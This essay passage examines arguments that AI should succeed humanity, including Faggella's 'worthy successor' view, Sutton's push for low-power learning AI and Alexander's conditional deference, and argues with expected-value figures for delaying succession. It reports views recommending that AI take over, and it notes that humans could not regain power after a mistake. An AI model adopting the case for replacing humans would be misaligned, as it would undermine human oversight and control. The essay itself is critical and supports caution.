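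Sutton is now hastening succession as well as welcoming it. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left a company run by the programmer John Carmack to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. A single H100 chip can use 700 watts. If Sutton succeeded, governments could no longer enforce a halt by inspecting large data centres, so his work could make restraint harder for everyone else. Because he wants change to be voluntary, he has a reason to consider whether other people want such AI before he builds it.

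### Successors worth having

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has tried to say which successors would deserve to replace humanity. In September 2025 he organized a symposium in New York on the "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI attended.

Faggella starts from the idea that consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of happiness and moral value that humans cannot imagine, he thinks humans should let it. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, and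 finds the case compelling despite disagreeing with him.

Scott Alexander has defended a more conditional view than Sutton's. In the critical essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) summarizes it as the claim that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. Almost everything then depends on whether the superintelligence really is benevolent.

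The reporter for Vox objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. This is a good answer to appeals to the point of view of the universe, but a weaker one to Faggella's argument, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too. The reporter also accepts that humans will not stay the same for a million years, and thinks humanists need a better account of which changes to want.

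Faggella's view gives its supporters strong reasons to delay succession. If only some successors are worthy, people need to know whether they are building one. Faggella treats this as an open question. In the notes to his podcast episode *Joscha Bach*, he says the series is about how people should "define and create a worthy successor". Wright (2026) interviewed him in January about the traits of such a successor and the kinds of succession to avoid.

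Consciousness is the hardest trait to check. An AI trained on human writing can describe joy and pain fluently, and nobody has a reliable test of whether it feels either. Giving the world to machines that felt nothing would be about the worst possible result by Faggella's standards. Progress on this question might take decades, and humans probably couldn't take power back if they later discovered a mistake.

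The future that supporters of a worthy successor hope for is so enormous that waiting would lose only a small fraction of its value, as in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. The main danger of waiting is again some other catastrophe, which has about a 1% chance over ten years by Carlsmith's rough figure. If successors built today have a 50% chance of being worthy, a ten-year delay is worthwhile as long as it raises that chance by more than about half a percentage point.

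A permanent halt, however, would lose nearly everything these supporters hope for. Suppose ten years of research would raise the chance of a worthy successor from 50% to 60%. If we also allow for other catastrophes, a halt would be worth attempting only if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 16%. Supporters who share Sutton's certainty that succession is inevitable should put that chance at zero, so they have less reason than anyone to object to waiting.
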